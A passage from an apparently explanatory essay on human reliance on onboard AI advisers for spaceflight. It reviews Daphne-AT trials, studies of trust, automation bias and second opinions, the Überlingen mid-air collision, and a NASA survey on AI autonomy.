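The third premise is that when two onboard AIs disagree, the crew would usually follow the right one. Researchers have tested how people work with one computer adviser more often than with two. The participants in these studies knew that nobody would die if they chose badly, so the results may not hold for a frightened crew.

### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Engineers at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT, an assistant to help astronauts with life-support faults. It compares telemetry with normal values, alerts the crew when a reading goes out of range, suggests causes and offers a repair procedure. It finds most of its answers in a knowledge graph, a database that links equipment to its known faults and the procedures for fixing them.

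In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues tested Daphne-AT on 12 people with backgrounds in science or engineering. Each worked on five faults with the assistant and five without, in a virtual copy of a NASA habitat. With Daphne-AT, they resolved an average of 4.1 of the five faults, compared with 2.7 without it, and took less time. They rated their mental workload on a standard NASA questionnaire at 46 out of 100 with the assistant and 66 without. If the assistant had no effect, differences this large in faults resolved and in workload would each occur by chance about 2 times in 1,000.

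Daniel Selva, who leads the Daphne-AT project, said on a TWiT podcast in 2025 that the system "pretty much always provided the right answer" in these tests. The participants therefore did well to follow it. The experiment shows that a good adviser helps people, but it does not show whether they would notice bad advice.

### The same assistant in HERA

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a sealed habitat in Houston where isolated crews simulate space missions. Daphne-AT helped crews there much less.

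| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Graduate students | Engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals |
| Length of the study | About two hours | 45 days per crew |
| Help without Daphne-AT | A manual of about ten pages | A one-page emergency chart |
| Effect of Daphne-AT on time | Faster | No significant difference |

Texas A&M Engineering reports that eight crews of four took part. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) counts four missions and 16 people, perhaps because the university's figure includes a later series of missions.

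In the study that Selva, Josan and colleagues describe in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, each crew member dealt with six faults individually, three with the assistant and three without. The crew of four then dealt with six harder faults together, using the assistant for three. After the first mission, the researchers reported improvements in performance, workload and situational awareness. Those results came from only four people, and later crews' times did not confirm the improvement.

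Selva suspects that the emergency chart explains much of the difference. The chart lists each fault's pattern of readings next to the procedure for fixing it. A trained person can look up a simple, familiar fault there at least as fast as with an assistant. Selva expects an assistant to be more useful when the fault is complicated or unknown. That is plausible, but Daphne-AT also worked from a list of known faults, so it might have done no better than the chart on a fault missing from both.

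The HERA crews also had more training and far more practice. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the assistant had no effect, because small studies can miss real effects. In another HERA experiment, with 16 people, crews that used software to help plan their day finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer scheduling rules than crews without it, but even those differences were not statistically significant.

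A second AI may look valuable when the only alternative is a single AI with no other aids, but a Mars crew would also have charts, procedures and months of practice. A fair comparison would test whether the second AI improves on all of these.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that speech recognition worked much worse in the HERA habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The software also confused words such as "two" and "too". Crew members holding hardware needed to talk to the assistant without touching it, which the first version did not allow. The researchers gave up on the conversational interface for that series of HERA missions.

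The first version also could not use the crew's observations. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a broken sensor, a crew member could look at the filter but could not enter what they saw. The researchers have since worked on a version that prompts the crew to make such checks and updates its diagnosis with the results. Two AIs would need the same ability, because an astronaut's inspection will often be the only evidence that can settle a disagreement between them.

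### Explanations and trust

A crew choosing between two AIs needs to trust the more accurate one more. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 2025) tested whether people do this. They divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an AI of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed spacecraft faults in two sessions, and the AI explained its recommendations in only one of them.

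People performed better, trusted the AI more and felt more confident when it gave explanations. The AI's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust in it. This counts against the third premise, because if people trust an inaccurate AI about as much as an accurate one, they may follow whichever gives better explanations.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on explanations, because only about ten people used an AI of each accuracy level, while everyone in the experiment worked both with and without explanations. Selva told TWiT that in later studies, which varied Daphne's accuracy, trust rose when Daphne was right and fell when it was wrong.

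A Mars crew would have little chance to adjust their trust this way during real emergencies. About five urgent incidents in three years would be too few to show that one AI was right 95% of the time and the other 80%. The crew would have to learn this in a simulator, where they could see the right answer after each exercise. They would need to keep practising during the flight, particularly after an update to either AI.

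*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that described in words how likely a diagnosis was with explanations that gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations were especially helpful then. When two AIs disagree, uncertainty is high, so each should probably show its figures and the readings behind them. The crew could then look for the reading on which the AIs differ.

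A medical study gives a reason for caution about explanations. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. These findings are compatible with the Daphne experiments if explanations make good advice easier to use and bad advice more convincing.

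Asking each astronaut to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AIs' answers could reduce this effect. This would take time, so it would suit a slow leak better than a fast one. The crew's own judgement may be most valuable when a sensor gives a false reading. In the medical study, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when an image contained unusual features or stray marks unrelated to the disease. A false sensor reading resembles a stray mark, so an astronaut might recognise one that misled both AIs.

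### Faults that nobody reports

People who use an automatic aid sometimes stop checking for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people who did the same tasks with and without an automated aid. When the aid worked properly, people who had it responded correctly 89% of the time, against 84% for those without it. But they missed events that the aid failed to report, and the comparison showed that having the aid caused at least some of these omissions. An onboard AI could similarly help the crew handle most faults while making them more likely to miss the ones it didn't report.

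A second person does not solve the problem of automation bias. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. A parallel study with professional pilots also found that the bias persisted in crews.

Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It may be easier to teach people to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. This is a reason to have the second system monitor the ship itself, because a system that only reviewed the first AI's diagnoses would have nothing to check when the first AI missed a fault.

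Two astronauts who rely on the same display can both miss a fault if the display shows nothing unusual. A second AI with its own access to the sensors could still raise an alarm, an advantage over a second crew member. But if the AI also missed the fault, the crew would be less likely to check for themselves, because neither system would have shown a problem.

### A second opinion

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation, they followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its correct ones. This happened whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI.

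A second opinion can make people more cautious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The effect on a Mars crew would depend on how often they choose the right AI when the two AIs disagree and how well they check the advice when the AIs agree.

Suppose again that two AIs each misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 faults, with an error correlation of 0.56. They disagree on 42 faults and are both wrong on 29. Suppose also that the crew choose the right AI in two-thirds of disagreements, and that when they check an AI's diagnosis themselves, they catch a fifth of its mistakes. These last two figures are invented.

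| Arrangement | Wrong diagnoses followed in 1,000 faults |
|---|---|
| One AI, and the crew check its diagnoses | 40 |
| Two AIs, and the crew still check when they agree | 37 |
| Two AIs, and the crew stop checking when they agree | 43 |

In this example, the second AI makes the crew slightly safer only if they keep checking the diagnoses. If agreement between the AIs reassures them enough to stop, they are worse off than with one AI. However, a crew that chose correctly in 90% of disagreements would follow only 33 wrong diagnoses even if they stopped checking, so good judgement when the AIs disagree could make up for complacency when they agree.

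Lu and colleagues also let some people decide when to ask for another person's opinion. In some cases, this reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations without making them reject more correct ones. Aboard the ship, the crew could consult the second AI when they doubted the first. This would save time in easy cases, but a crew with automation bias might not doubt the first AI when it was wrong. As a compromise, the second AI could run all the time and interrupt only when it would recommend a different next step.

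None of the participants was an astronaut in a damaged ship. HERA would be a better place to test paired systems. Researchers could give a crew two assistants, make one of them wrong in some exercises, and count how often the crew chose the right one. They would need about 47 disagreements between the assistants to distinguish people who choose correctly 70% of the time from people who are guessing.

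The Daphne-AT design gave each HERA crew 24 individual exercises. If the assistants disagreed in a third of them, each mission would provide eight disagreements. The experiment would then take six missions, but a year's campaign had four. The researchers would also need to record how long each decision took, because a correct choice may come too late to help.

### When advice from Earth arrives late

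Mission Control would also advise the crew, but its answers would arrive late. In 2016, Kintz and colleagues reported an experiment in which three astronauts on the space station and 18 people on the ground did some tasks with normal communication and others with a delay of 50 seconds each way. With the delay, the crew reported lower well-being and poorer communication, and stress and frustration rose. Interviews suggested that the delay did the most harm in tasks that needed a lot of discussion.

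Three astronauts are a very small sample, and the results rely on their own reports. The longest delay at Mars, 22 minutes, would be about 26 times as long as the 50-second delay. People can still try to hold a conversation with a 50-second delay and become annoyed when it goes wrong, but with a 22-minute delay they would have to exchange complete messages and keep working in between.

Onboard AI would fill some of that gap, but its advice could conflict with Houston's. The crew might follow the AI's diagnosis for half an hour, then receive a message from Houston recommending the opposite. Houston would have more specialists but older data. Before a midair collision over Germany in 2002, pilots had less than a minute to choose between conflicting instructions from their cockpit collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller.

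### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near the town of Überlingen. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate, so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend. The last minute went as follows:

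1. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They began to do so.
3. With 36 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
4. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system said "climb". Another answered that the controller was guiding them down.
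5. The Boeing followed TCAS and the Tupolev followed the controller, so both descended until they collided.

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to the official report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The Tupolev carried 69 of them and the Boeing two (FAA, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*). More than 40 of the passengers were schoolchildren (Swissinfo, *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*). German investigators blamed both the controller, who was working alone and ordered the descent too late, and the Tupolev's pilots, who did not follow TCAS.

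The pilots had no clear rule to follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international regulations on how to respond to TCAS warnings were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a pilot's guide to TCAS even described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's.

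Either adviser could have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed it. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend, and the Boeing would have passed above it by staying level. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different advisers. The same could happen on a spacecraft if an alarm sounded while two astronauts were in separate modules. One might open a valve on the first AI's advice while the other shut down the pump on the second AI's advice, and the result could be worse than either plan alone.

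A ship with two AIs would therefore need a rule, set before launch, for what the crew should do when the AIs disagree. Aviation had good reasons to rank TCAS first, because it measures the distance between the aircraft directly and coordinates their movements. If the two onboard AIs were of similar quality, there would be no such reason to rank one above the other. Always following the main AI would prevent confusion, but the crew would then follow wrong diagnoses as often as if they had only that AI.

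A better rule would depend on the time available. The crew would carry out safing first, whatever either AI recommended. If they had a few minutes and could not test the diagnoses, they would take the action that would do the least damage if wrong. During the 2015 ammonia alarm, that would have meant keeping the module closed. With more time, they would test the diagnoses before acting on either.

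Messages from Earth would need a rule too. The controller at Überlingen had information that was seconds old, while Houston's could be 44 minutes old by the time the crew read its advice. Each message could list the readings the advice depended on. If any of those had changed, the crew would treat the message as analysis rather than an instruction.

### What astronauts want from an AI

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed people who might have to work with AI systems about what they would accept. The survey went to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, whose members take part in simulated missions. Of these 123 people, 25 completed it. Most respondents were analog astronauts, and about three in ten had flown in space.

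The survey described four situations: running life support, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while its backup worked, and responding to a hole in the hull. Nobody wanted a fully autonomous AI. The most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times. As the situations became more dangerous, more respondents wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors, and in one situation 92% did.

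Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, which applies to an answer that half the respondents chose. The uncertainty is smaller for full autonomy, which nobody chose. Even if the 25 respondents were a random sample, up to about 12 of the 123 people could still favour it. The respondents also volunteered, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

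The survey measures what crews would accept, which matters because astronauts are unlikely to use an AI they distrust, but it can't show what would keep them alive. In HERA, the pilots tended to be more reluctant to use Daphne-AT, and Selva thought they felt more responsible and wanted to stay in control. Since Daphne-AT was nearly always right in those tests, their caution could only have slowed them down. If the AI had been less accurate, the same caution might have protected them from its mistakes.

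A crew that can override the AI at any time can stop a fatal mistake, but can also cancel a correct action. NASA's rules require an override, but whether it makes the crew safer overall depends on how often they use it correctly, which the survey did not test.

Up to 84% of respondents wanted the AI to explain its decisions fully. One would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. Performance relates more directly to safety, since a system can give a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. But to show 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, the AI would have to diagnose 299 test faults in a row correctly. An explanation would still help the crew with a fault unlike any in the tests.

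Another respondent wanted the AI frozen for the flight, so that it stayed identical to a copy on the ground. This would probably improve safety, partly because the crew would keep working with the same AI they had trained with. Every respondent wanted to help develop and train the AI they would fly with. The automation-bias experiments partly support this, as long as the training includes cases where the AI is wrong, because practising only with a reliable AI could teach the crew to stop checking it.

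One respondent asked what would happen if a micrometeorite hit the server "and all of its backups", and wanted clear procedures for working without AI. None of Anderson's four situations involved two AIs, but a crew with two would also need such procedures. The crew would need to practise them regularly, with both AIs switched off, to keep skills they would otherwise seldom use.
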